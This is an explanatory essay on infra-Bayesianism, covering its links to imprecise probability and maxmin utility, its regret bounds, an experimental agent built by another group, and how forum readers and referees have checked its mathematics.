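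Tian and colleagues' algorithm never models the opponent. For each state, it keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come, with a bonus for states it has rarely visited, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that have worked best. An agent can therefore secure a guaranteed reward without identifying the true distribution, which is much of what infra-Bayesian learning is meant to achieve. They released the paper in October 2020, two months after Appel and Kosoy began their forum sequence.

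For example, five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint moves, so an earlier bound by Xie and colleagues, for learners that see those moves, would contain a factor of about 30 million. The new bound avoids this factor because it does not depend on the number of opposing moves. This matters even more when the "opponent" stands for everything in the world that an agent cannot model.

The table compares the main results on learning against the guaranteed value.

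| Result | Learner sees the opponent's moves | Opponent can react within the step | Growth of regret with episodes | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No | T^(1/2) | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | No | Yes | T^(1/2) | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | T^(1/2) | No |

Appel and Kosoy think it is unnatural for their purposes to assume that the learner sees the opponent's moves, since nature has no visible moves. They added a much more general class of models and the faster rate for an opponent that can react. A learning theorist who knew Tian and colleagues' paper would probably find the basic idea familiar and the generality new.

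### Which constructions imprecise probability already had

Peter Walley built his theory of imprecise probability around the lower prevision, the highest price at which an agent is willing to buy a gamble. For the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 on heads has a lower prevision of 0.3. Its infra-Bayesian value is also 0.3, and the two values are equal for every gamble. The lowest expected values over a credal set always form a coherent lower prevision. Coherence requires, among other things, that doubling a gamble's payoffs doubles its price. Conversely, *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) restates the result that a coherent lower prevision corresponds to a credal set, and *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives the formula for recovering the set from the lower expectations. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that consists only of credal sets is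 therefore a standard object in the field.

The decision rule is just as old. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if it had a set of priors and chose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. One of the axioms is, roughly, that an agent indifferent between two gambles likes a hedge between them at least as much as either one.

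Kosoy's thesis illustrates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on the unknown urn less, whichever colour they bet on. No single prior can explain this, because the values of the red and black bets on either urn would have to add up to $100. A credal set can explain it. For example, if the share of red balls in the unknown urn may be anywhere from 40% to 60%, each bet on that urn is worth $40, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50.

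However, not all specialists accept the worst-case rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several ways to choose with the same credal set. One well-known alternative, maximality, rejects an option only if another has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set. If the coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, maximality rejects a sure payment of 0.35, because a bet on tails is always worth at least 0.4. But it does not choose between heads and tails, since each is better for some values in the range. The infra-Bayesian agent picks tails because its worst case is better. A researcher could accept every infra-Bayesian theorem and still think an agent has no good reason to settle such choices by comparing worst-case expected rewards.

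The field has no agreed rule for updating either. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise model. An agent that takes the obvious approach, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, can end up acting against its own plans.

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or blue, winning 1 if the bet is correct. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on blue, because that plan wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion. The plan to bet on red might win with a probability of only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. But once the agent learns that the ball is not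 yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution, it bets on red, because red has a chance of at least 1/3 while the chance of blue could be zero.

Gilboa and Schmeidler described a family of rules that avoid this in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). An agent following such a rule compares its remaining options as if the reward from events that did not happen still counted. In the urn example, it keeps the original probabilities and adds to each bet's value the chance of yellow times the prize for yellow. Blue is then worth at least 2/3 and red at least 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

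The infra-Bayesian update does the same calculation, with the chance of "not yellow" as each distribution's scaling factor and the expected reward from yellow as its constant. The core of the rule that Appel and Kosoy presented in 2020 was therefore 27 years old. An equally old objection is that the agent's choice depends on a prize it can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, the same agent would bet on red after the same observation. Defenders of the rule can reply that the agent's choice was also the best plan in advance.

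Infradistributions go further than lower previsions because they treat the result of such an update as a state of belief in its own right. If yellow pays 0.5 in the same urn and the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, a bet that pays 0.5 on blue has a guaranteed value of 1/3, including the fixed payoff for yellow. If the blue prize doubles to 1, the guaranteed value stays at 1/3, because the worst case is now that all 60 uncertain balls are yellow. Under a coherent lower prevision, the value would have to double with the prize. No credal set over red and blue can therefore describe this agent, but an infradistribution can, and the agent can update it again.

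Even this generalisation has a partial precedent in economics. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini published a theory of "variational preferences", in which the agent adds a separate constant to the expected utility under each distribution before taking the minimum. An infradistribution whose scaling factors are all 1 gives the same rule. Appel and Kosoy's more distinctive contribution is to use infradistributions in a theory of learning. The classic works on lower previsions and maxmin utility do not address how much reward an agent loses while it learns which credal set is correct.

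### Why specialists in imprecise probability have said so little

The International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities (ISIPTA) is the field's conference and takes place every two years. According to dblp's *14th ISIPTA 2025*, the latest meeting was in Bielefeld, Germany, from 15 to 18 July 2025. ML Anthology's *ISIPTA 2025* lists 27 papers from it. None has infra-Bayesianism in its title, and neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author. Some of the papers may still cite the theory in passing.

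Other searches found little more. Caprio and colleagues' review of earlier research on credal sets and how to update them does not mention infra-Bayesianism. A search for "infra-Bayesianism" in one collection of arXiv papers returned only Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues' *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). That search would miss papers that use only terms such as "robust" or "imprecise", as Kosoy and Appel's refereed papers do in their titles and abstracts.

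Aryal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Abbas Edalat, Pietro Di Gianantonio and Amin Farjudian that gives credal sets a foundation in domain theory, a branch of mathematics that studies computation through successive approximations. The citation shows that people working on infra-Bayesianism read current research on imprecise probability, but it is not evidence that imprecise-probability researchers are interested in infra-Bayesianism.

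Specialists have probably said little about infra-Bayesian research largely because it first appeared in an unfamiliar venue. Until mid-2025, they would have had to find the theory on a discussion site and learn its notation from long posts. The refereed papers then appeared where learning theorists would see them, and Ito and colleagues cited one within about seven months of its publication. Specialists in imprecise probability have had less reason to come across those papers. The journal paper also came out in the same month as the 2025 symposium, so contributors to the symposium could hardly have responded to it.

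The two groups also ask different questions. Many of the 2025 symposium papers are about coherence, conditioning, classifiers or networks of credal sets, and none has "regret" in its title. But Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon did present a paper there on an AI safety topic, the off-switch problem, which concerns whether an AI system would let people turn it off.

Researchers who study idealised agents can also use imprecise probability without infra-Bayesianism. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable hypotheses about its environment. Some of those hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities they give to the possible continuations add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating the missing probability as total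 ignorance is just as natural as interpreting it as the agent's chance of dying, and they calculate expected utility with a standard tool of imprecise probability.

Limited novelty may also help explain the lack of comment. A specialist who opened the 2020 sequence would have recognised credal sets, the worst-case rule and perhaps the update, and might have seen no reason to respond. This is a weaker explanation for the lack of comment on general infradistributions and the regret bounds. None of the three explanations implies that a specialist studied the theory and rejected it, so the lack of comment should not count as a negative review.

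### An experimental test by another group

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. Their May 2026 paper has fifteen authors, most of them at universities, and a workshop at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted it. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author, and all funding and logistical support came from Kairos and SPAR, a programme in which mentors supervise AI safety projects. Paul Rapoport, who led the project as its mentor, had received the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 grant for work on infra-Bayesian agents. The test was therefore separate from CORAL, but Rapoport already had an interest in the theory.

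The group worked from forum posts by Kosoy, Appel and Gelb and cited none of the three refereed papers. Its agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of corner points, each with a distribution, a scaling factor and a constant. A finite list is enough because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so never creates new corners. The code implements general infradistributions and their update rule, which the main results of the refereed papers do not use.

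As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single corner point and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits. The agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses, as the theory predicts.

They then tested Knightian uncertainty, where an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. One arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, so the agent averages 0.3 less per round than the first arm would pay. An agent that always chose the first arm could average 0.5 less than the second would pay.

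Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the second arm too. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a sensible prior would do worse. It also measures regret against the better arm in the actual environment, whereas the refereed papers use the best guaranteed reward as the benchmark. The infra-Bayesian agent had no regret by that benchmark.

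Another test used a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. The test gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent that maximizes expected reward would have made the same choices.

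The most informative experiment was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse possibility. The Bayesian agents had a prior that was either correct or badly wrong. "Greedy" agents always took the action that currently looked best, while Thompson sampling agents drew a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acted on it.

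| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
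| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent typically chose that arm 99 times. It had worked out which arm gave the higher reward but avoided that arm in case it was the trap.

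The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage over Bayesian agents depends on how wrong their prior is. The reported regrets imply that, in the risky world, the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, for an average loss of 10. A greedy Bayesian that assigns probability q to the risky world values this arm at 0.7 − 10q and the safe arm at 0.3. It would therefore avoid the trap whenever q was above 4%, even if it was unsure which world it was in. Aryal and colleagues tested only 1% and 99%, so their experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that is very confident and wrong.

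The experiment measures how much worse a cautious agent typically does when the danger is absent, whereas a regret bound only limits the worst loss across a whole class of problems. The implementation also shows that people outside CORAL could turn the forum definitions into a working agent, which would have been difficult if those definitions were seriously incomplete. It cannot confirm the general theorems, because a few small examples could all match the predictions even if a proof contained an error.

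So far the agent handles only problems with a few possible outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no state that carries over between decisions. Aryal and colleagues report that they have begun extending it to multi-step decisions, where earlier actions affect later choices.

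## What forum readers have judged and checked

Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could examine infra-Bayesianism almost five years before a journal published any of it. In most of their comments, they ask what the theory means or question whether an agent should plan for the worst case. In a few, they point out mistakes in the mathematics, most of them small. Hardly anyone has claimed to understand the whole 2020 sequence.

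### How the forums assess a post

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, vote on posts and comment. A post's points are its upvotes minus its downvotes, with votes from established users counting for more. Only approved members can post or comment directly on the Alignment Forum. They have usually contributed to alignment research, but they don't have to know any measure theory. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong comments to the Alignment Forum.

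LessWrong also holds an annual review to find the posts that have held up best over time. Posts become eligible at the end of the year after they were published. Users write reviews and vote, and the site features the top fifty or so. Authors may review their own posts, and reviewers don't have to say what they checked.

Appel and Kosoy thanked Alex Mennen for comments that made drafts of their 2020 introduction much easier to follow, and two other people for help with editing. They also invited readers with the right mathematical skills to work through the sequence together on a Discord server. Any errors those readers found may not appear in the public comments.

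### Points and comments

The table gives figures from LessWrong's index of posts on the theory.

| Post | Date | Reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the sequence | August 2020 | 14 minutes | 111 | 62 |
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory" | August 2020 | 29 minutes | 41 | 20 |
| "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" | August 2020 | 39 minutes | 22 | 7 |
| Five posts of proofs | August 2020 | 153 minutes | 8 each | 0 |
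| "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" | December 2020 | 61 minutes | 22 | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | November 2021 | 42 minutes | 115 | 24 |
| Two posts of physicalism proofs | November 2021 | 46 minutes | 9 each | 0 |

In the 2020 sequence, more technical posts drew less response. The introduction, which contains no proofs, has almost three times as many points as the post that sets out the basic mathematics. The only comment on "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" came from one of its authors, who added more results and their proofs. The index lists eleven posts of proofs, including four by Gelb from 2025. They have a combined reading time of 223 minutes and no public comments. A score of eight or nine points doesn't show that many people read the proofs, because a few votes from established users are enough to reach it.

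Two of the highest scores went to attempts to make the theory easier to understand. A series of videos for beginners has 140 points, and the 2022 advertisement for someone to explain the theory has 130. Discussion of the original posts has nearly stopped. The introduction already had 110 points and 62 comments in an older version of LessWrong's index, and the number of comments hasn't changed since.

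Readers have upvoted criticism as well as praise. A detailed, mostly critical review from February 2023 has 109 points, about as many as the introduction. But "Against Infrabayesianism", a one-minute read from 2025, has −15.

### The annual reviews of two posts

The introduction has two reviews and the physicalism post has one. Appel, who wrote one of the reviews of the introduction, still endorsed the post and considered the research large and tractable, but thought he could now explain much of the mathematics better than the existing posts did. He was writing a textbook and had prepared a set of exercises that would let readers reconstruct a good part of the theory. Anyone who completed them would be testing the definitions and some of the results. Appel said he had received little feedback on the exercises because useful feedback required someone to work through the whole set.

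The other reader who reviewed the introduction called the sequence their favourite work of 2020 on agent foundations, though they said this "without actually understanding it". They liked the idea of hypotheses that describe only a small part of the world, and thought it a productive way to think about the brain, which cannot assign a probability to everything. They also noted that the theory still relied on physically impossible operations, such as calculations over all possible hypotheses.

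Kosoy reviewed her own physicalism post about a year after it appeared. She wrote that she had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on its open questions. She also described an alignment proposal she had built on it, which she considered the most promising direction she knew of.

Two of the three reviews are by the authors, and the third is by someone who admitted not understanding the work. The reviewers discuss its promise and how clearly it is explained, but none reports checking a proof. The published results of the vote on posts from 2020 link to the introduction, so it was at least a candidate, but voters had little independent technical assessment to go on.

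### Objections to planning for the worst case

The introduction, the physicalism post and Gelb's August 2025 post about credal sets have 94 comments in total. The introduction has 62 of these, in about fifteen exchanges. In most of the exchanges, readers asked for clarification about worst-case planning and the update rule or objected to them. One exchange was about a disputed mathematical remark and another was about a typo. Readers asked for explanations more often under the physicalism post, where one was "very very confused" by infra-Bayesianism and others found the mathematics intimidating. Another forgot what the symbols meant soon after reading their definitions.

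Forum readers have suggested at least four times that an agent that plans for the worst would behave absurdly. It might act as though it were about to have a stroke or a meteor were about to hit. It might blow up a physics laboratory in case a particle it did not understand was controlling the laboratory's computer. Or it might burn all available energy so that nothing hostile could use it.

The authors answered that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and that it has a prior over hypotheses. For the worry about energy, suppose acting normally is worth 1 under a normal hypothesis and 0 under a hostile one, in which harm grows with the available energy. Burning the energy is worth 0.4 under both. If the agent gives the normal hypothesis a probability of 0.9, acting normally is worth 0.9 and burning the energy 0.4. It would burn the energy only if it gave the hostile hypothesis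 a probability above 0.6. A hypothesis under which every action leads to the same disaster doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers the value of every action equally.

This reply answers the crude version of the objection, but one of the authors agreed that an agent with no probability estimate for the meteor would spend much of its time saying tearful goodbyes. How sensibly an infra-Bayesian agent behaves therefore depends on which uncertainties its designer puts in the hypotheses and which in the prior. Appel and Kosoy had not worked out in general which hypotheses allow an agent to learn good behaviour, and said that this was on their agenda.

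Another reader questioned the update rule with a variant of the introduction's example. An agent must call heads or tails in one of two worlds and has no probability for either. In world A, calling heads earns 1 and calling tails earns 0. In world B, the rewards are reversed. Neither call guarantees any reward, so the agent is indifferent and picks heads. It then learns that a fair coin had landed heads. Had the coin landed tails, calling tails would have earned 1 in world A and calling heads 0, while either call would have earned 0.5 in world B.

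An agent that plans for both sides of the coin would call tails if the coin landed tails. If it also calls heads when the coin lands heads, its average payoff is 1 in world A but only 0.25 in world B. If it calls tails instead, it averages 0.5 in world A and 0.75 in world B. Calling tails guarantees an average of at least 0.5, twice what calling heads guarantees, so the agent should change its mind, even though nothing it has learned affects the payoff of either call now.

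The reader asked whether this was a new kind of inconsistency. Someone replied by comparing it to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin, sees tails and asks for $10. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid $100 to anyone it expected to hand over the $10 after tails. People who would pay in that case have a reason to change their call in this one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule had already faced the same objection, that the agent's choice depends on rewards it can no longer receive. The calculation is correct, but people disagree about whether a rational agent should follow it.

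A reader of the critical review raised a similar doubt about the Nirvana trick, arguing that if the modeller has to add an infinite reward by hand to make the agent ignore false predictions, the theory only returns what the modeller put in. Kosoy answered that a newer formulation does not use the trick. She thought the real test was learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in some repeated games that resemble Newcomb's problem, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it, provided the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

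### Corrections to the mathematics

The clearest public correction concerns Gelb's post on credal sets, part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb describes the set of all deterministic policies as a subset of a product space. A policy specifies an action for each history the agent could encounter, while a point in the product space specifies one for every history, including those the agent's own choices rule out. A reader asked how the set of policies could be a subset of that space.

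Suppose an agent chooses action a or b, receives one uninformative signal and then chooses a or b again. A point in the product space specifies three actions: the first choice, the second choice after a, and the second choice after b. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points. But an agent that starts with a never needs a plan for what follows b, and vice versa, so there are only four distinct policies. Each policy corresponds to a pair of points that differ only in the action for the history that cannot arise. The set of policies is therefore a quotient of the product space, in which each pair counts as one element.

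The reply accepted the reader's correction and added that the policies could also form a closed subset of a different product space. One way to build such a space is to add an "undefined" symbol to the list of actions.

The mistake could have mattered, because the post uses the compactness of the set of policies to prove that a best policy exists, and a subset of a compact space need not be compact. But a quotient of a compact space is always compact, and the product space is compact because there are finitely many actions, so the conclusion still holds. The post still has the old wording.

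The same reader proposed a second correction, which was wrong. The post says that an open set in this space is a union of basis sets, each of which restricts the action after only finitely many histories, separately for each history. The reader thought that every open set was itself a basis set. Someone disagreed in a reply, and the reader then found a counterexample, the set of infinite sequences of zeros and ones that contain at least one 1. This set is open because it is the union, over all positions, of the sets of sequences with a 1 in that position. It is not a basis set, because any basis set that excludes the all-zero sequence must forbid a zero in some position, which also excludes sequences with a zero there and a 1 elsewhere.

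Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method whose prior covers every computable pattern. Appel and Kosoy remarked in the introduction that its hypotheses include nothing as hard to compute as the method itself. A reader objected in the comments that the hypotheses only have to be computable in a weak sense, as the limit of approximations from below, and that the Solomonoff prior is itself computable in this sense.

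The reply showed how to construct, for any prior over sequences of bits, a sequence that the prior never learns to predict. The next bit is 1 whenever the prior gives a 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the prior gives a 1 a probability of 70%, the next bit is 0. The prior therefore never gives more than an even chance to the bit that occurs. The reader and the authors were largely using different notions of difficulty, and the reader's point about the prior is still correct. Appel and Kosoy left the remark unchanged, and no theorem depends on it.

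A reader pointed out a missing "if" in the description of the introduction's main example. The authors later edited the post to recommend Gelb's sequence, but the "if" is still missing.

Kosoy was quicker to correct the post *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021). When a reader noticed that it called a set a function, although only the set's members are functions, she fixed the wording. Another exchange settled that a function's support is the set of points where it is not zero. A third reader asked what the set of physical states added to the theory, since the agent's loss did not seem to depend on it. Kosoy pointed out errors in the reader's notation, but the question led her to suggest that it might be possible to reformulate the framework without that set.

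No one in these three discussions reported an error in a main theorem, though someone could have done so under another post, on Discord or in private. In public, the authors corrected readers more often than the reverse. For example, one reader of the credal-sets post suggested a different definition of regret, but withdrew it after Kosoy pointed out that it did nothing for environments outside the learner's hypotheses.

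Kosoy's spouse made a more substantial correction. In her answer about the Nirvana trick, Kosoy had argued that nobody should expect an agent to do well when the outcome depends on its response to something it can never observe. She had drawn partly on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and her spouse pointed out that she had misdescribed it, because a physicalist agent would take only one box in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Kosoy acknowledged the mistake and gave two more complicated examples in which such an agent might still take both.

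Appel and Kosoy made the largest revisions themselves. They recalled that the sequence began as a write-up of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, until they worked through the details and found that the earlier approach "didn't really work". In December 2020, four months after the sequence began, they changed the definition of an infradistribution. The original version assigned expected values only to quantities between 0 and 1, and the new one covers any bounded quantity that varies continuously. Appel reported spending a month trying to make the old version work before giving up. One of them later said that "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" had not held up nearly as well as "Basic Inframeasure Theory".

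### The monotonicity objection

Readers raised one serious conceptual problem, which concerns the monotonicity principle. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent judges outcomes by which computations the universe runs, and the principle requires that its loss never rise when the universe runs more of them. Kosoy acknowledged that this has odd consequences: the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, no outcome is worse than death for a selfish agent, and creating another, separate world can never make things worse.

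In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires that having neither experience is at least as bad as having only one, and that having only one is at least as bad as having both. Even if the red room were a torture chamber, the agent could not prefer having only the green room experience to having both.

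A reader asked how such a theory could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she did not know, but sketched several possible answers. In her review a year later, she called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. A commenter on the critical review called the problem fatal.

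The objection to the monotonicity principle does not affect the theorems about bandits and robust decisions, which do not use the principle. But an alignment proposal would need to describe human values, and the objection counts against using physicalism to do so. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren posted "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism", which, judging by its title, tries to remove the principle. LessWrong lists the post with 43 points and no comments.

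### How much the public judges had read

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, posted a draft summary of the sequence under its introduction. He said that Filan's (2021) interview with Kosoy had finally helped him understand the sequence well enough to summarise it. Shah thought the theory was significant progress towards understanding agents that are part of their environment, but said he did not understand it very well yet.

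Shah's summary credited infra-Bayesianism with a formal way to make decisions without assigning probabilities to everything. Kosoy, who co-wrote the sequence, replied that such methods already existed and that the new contribution was to combine them with reinforcement learning and apply them to problems such as Newcomb's. Shah accepted the correction. He had followed the sequence closely but still overestimated its novelty, and his readers might have done the same if Kosoy had not replied.

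Shah also asked why the agent should assume the worst. He suspected that planning for the best case would give the same results if a false prediction brought an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward. Kosoy agreed that this would work for Newcomb's problem, but argued that only worst-case planning gives a guarantee, because an agent that learns a true hypothesis can then count on at least the worst-case reward under that hypothesis. She added that almost any guarantee one might want could take an infra-Bayesian form, but the theorem she cited was unpublished, so readers could not check that claim.

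Shah also asked whether some fact about the world should determine which general infradistribution an agent uses. He thought he and Kosoy agreed about the mathematics, but he was confused about its philosophical meaning. Kosoy answered that a credal set can be read as a claim about the world, namely that the true distribution is in the set. She suggested thinking of a general infradistribution as a fuzzy set, where the guaranteed reward varies with the true distribution instead of applying only when that distribution is inside a boundary.

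A reader who had spent far longer on the theory wrote the critical review of February 2023. He had a background in pure mathematics and was near the end of a three-and-a-half-month fellowship with Kosoy as his mentor. He said he had not come close to understanding infra-Bayesianism in detail, and he reported Kosoy's view that only three people in the world fully understood the 2020 sequence. A commenter asked who the third person was. The other two were presumably Kosoy and Appel, which would leave at most one independent reader.

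The reviewer doubted that the theory would help with alignment. He expected the first dangerous AI systems to be collections of rough methods, too unlike ideal agents for a theory of ideal agents to be much use in understanding them. He compared them to Napoleon, whose opponents would hardly have predicted his movements better if they had known the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. He also found that the imposing mathematics had produced surprisingly few results, though he thought the output impressive for two people working for a few years on hard problems.

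The reviewer advised newcomers to attempt the underlying problems themselves before spending months on the details. He still supported Kosoy's decision to continue. Kosoy replied that it was unfair to say physicalism had produced no results, since the original post contained theorems, though not major ones. The reviewer partly conceded the point. His doubts about relevance are better informed than most outside opinions, but he did not find any theorem false.

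In 2022 a LessWrong user asked MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky whether he had followed infra-Bayesian research and understood it well enough to comment. The user noted that Kosoy claimed to have a concrete path to a theory of rational agents, which Yudkowsky considered a distant prospect. The user wrote that readers would ideally evaluate this claim themselves, but very few seemed able to, so the theory had received little discussion. The user added that those who did discuss it seemed reasonably impressed. Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered.

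### Explanations by outsiders

Several people have learned enough of the theory to explain it to others. LessWrong's index lists Adam Shimi's "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" (January 2021), Thomas Larsen's account of realizability and decision theory (May 2022), a short introduction by a user called Jan (May 2022), and another elementary introduction (September 2023). The mathematician who wrote the critical review followed it with a non-technical explanation.

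These explanations are better evidence of engagement than votes, because a writer who restates a definition has to decide what it means and may notice if it makes no sense. They can also reveal limitations. Larsen explained why infra-Bayesianism fails on some versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the reader who later criticised the Nirvana trick cited that explanation. But most of these writers wanted to make the ideas accessible, which a writer can do without working through the long proofs.

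One reader tried to explain the physicalism post's bridge transform, the construction that works out which computations the universe runs. The agent cannot run every program, so it is uncertain about their outputs as well as about the physical world. Suppose there are three possible sets of outputs, X, Y and Z, and two possible physical states, A and B. The agent thinks any of the three could be true in state A, but only X or Y in state B.

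In state A, the universe may not be running any computation that distinguishes the three possibilities. In state B, the physical facts rule out Z, so in the theory's terms the universe must be running some computation whose result excludes Z. The reader worked through a case like this from the definitions and proposed an interpretation of each condition, but was only guessing about whether the requirement that the resulting set be closed carried over.

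## Which kinds of review can establish that a proof is correct

Forum readers have corrected individual passages of infra-Bayesian mathematics, but none appears to have reported checking one of its long proofs from beginning to end. A single false step can leave a theorem unproved, so it matters how much of the proof a review covers. Forum readers and referees largely decide how much to read. In formal verification, someone writes the whole proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step.

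| Method | Who checks | How much they check | What the public can see afterwards | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reading | Anyone who chooses to | Often the introduction and definitions, rarely the long proofs | Comments and edits, if there are any | Errors in proofs that nobody opens |
| Conference refereeing | Specialists, within a few months | The main text, and as much of the appendices as they choose | The acceptance | Errors in appendices |
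| Journal refereeing | Specialists chosen by an editor, usually with more time | As much as they think necessary | The acceptance, the editor's name and the dates | Subtle errors that author and referee both overlook |
| Formal verification | A program, and people who read the theorem and definitions | Every step | Code that anyone can run again | A theorem or definition that doesn't say what its author meant |

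### What a partial check can miss

Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The proof then has about an 18% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.999^200). If one reader picks 50 steps at random and checks them perfectly, 150 steps remain unchecked, and the chance that an error remains is about 14%. Another reader checks all 200 steps but notices only 80% of errors. Each step then has a 0.02% chance of containing an error that this reader misses, which adds up to about a 4% chance for the whole proof. The first reader would have to check 160 steps to reach the same 4%.

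A second reader who also notices 80% of errors would reduce the 4% to 0.8% if the two readers miss errors independently. If they miss the same errors, the figure would stay at 4%.

The example also assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but in real proofs they tend to cluster where the argument is hardest. Suppose 180 of the steps are routine and safe, and each of the other 20 has a 1% chance of being wrong. The overall chance of an error is still about 18%. A specialist who recognises the 20 hard steps can remove almost all of that risk by reading a tenth of the proof. A reviewer who can follow only the routine steps doesn't reduce the risk at all.

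One misunderstanding can also cause many errors. If an author misremembers a standard theorem and uses it in 50 steps, a random sample of 50 steps will almost certainly include at least one of them, but a reader who misremembers the theorem in the same way will approve every step that uses it. The choice of reader therefore matters a great deal. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews, only the reader who knew the relevant literature reported the gaps in MIRI's proof.

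### How much of a paper referees have to read

Two of the three refereed infra-Bayesian papers appeared at COLT. For 2026, COLT's *Call for Papers* limited the main text to 12 pages and set no limit on appendices. Authors had to include every proof, but referees were to judge a paper's contribution, novelty and significance "primarily based on the main paper (without appendices)". This instruction did not cover correctness, so a referee who doubted a result still had good reason to check its proof, but the call did not require anyone to read the appendices. Submissions closed on 4 February and authors were due to hear by 4 May, which left three months for the reviews, the authors' replies and the decisions. COLT has kept the rule on appendices in its current call.

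Other machine learning conferences have similar policies. ALT, a smaller conference on learning theory, warns authors in its *Submission instructions* that anything after the first 12 pages "may not be read by reviewers". ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, lets reviewers decide whether to consult an appendix. It tells them that assessing a paper's claims "may involve verifying proofs".

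Appel and Kosoy's 2025 conference paper is 83 pages long. About the first 13 pages explain the results, and most of the rest is proofs. Under rules like those for 2026, a referee could recommend such a paper after reading less than a sixth of it, though a conscientious one might read much more.

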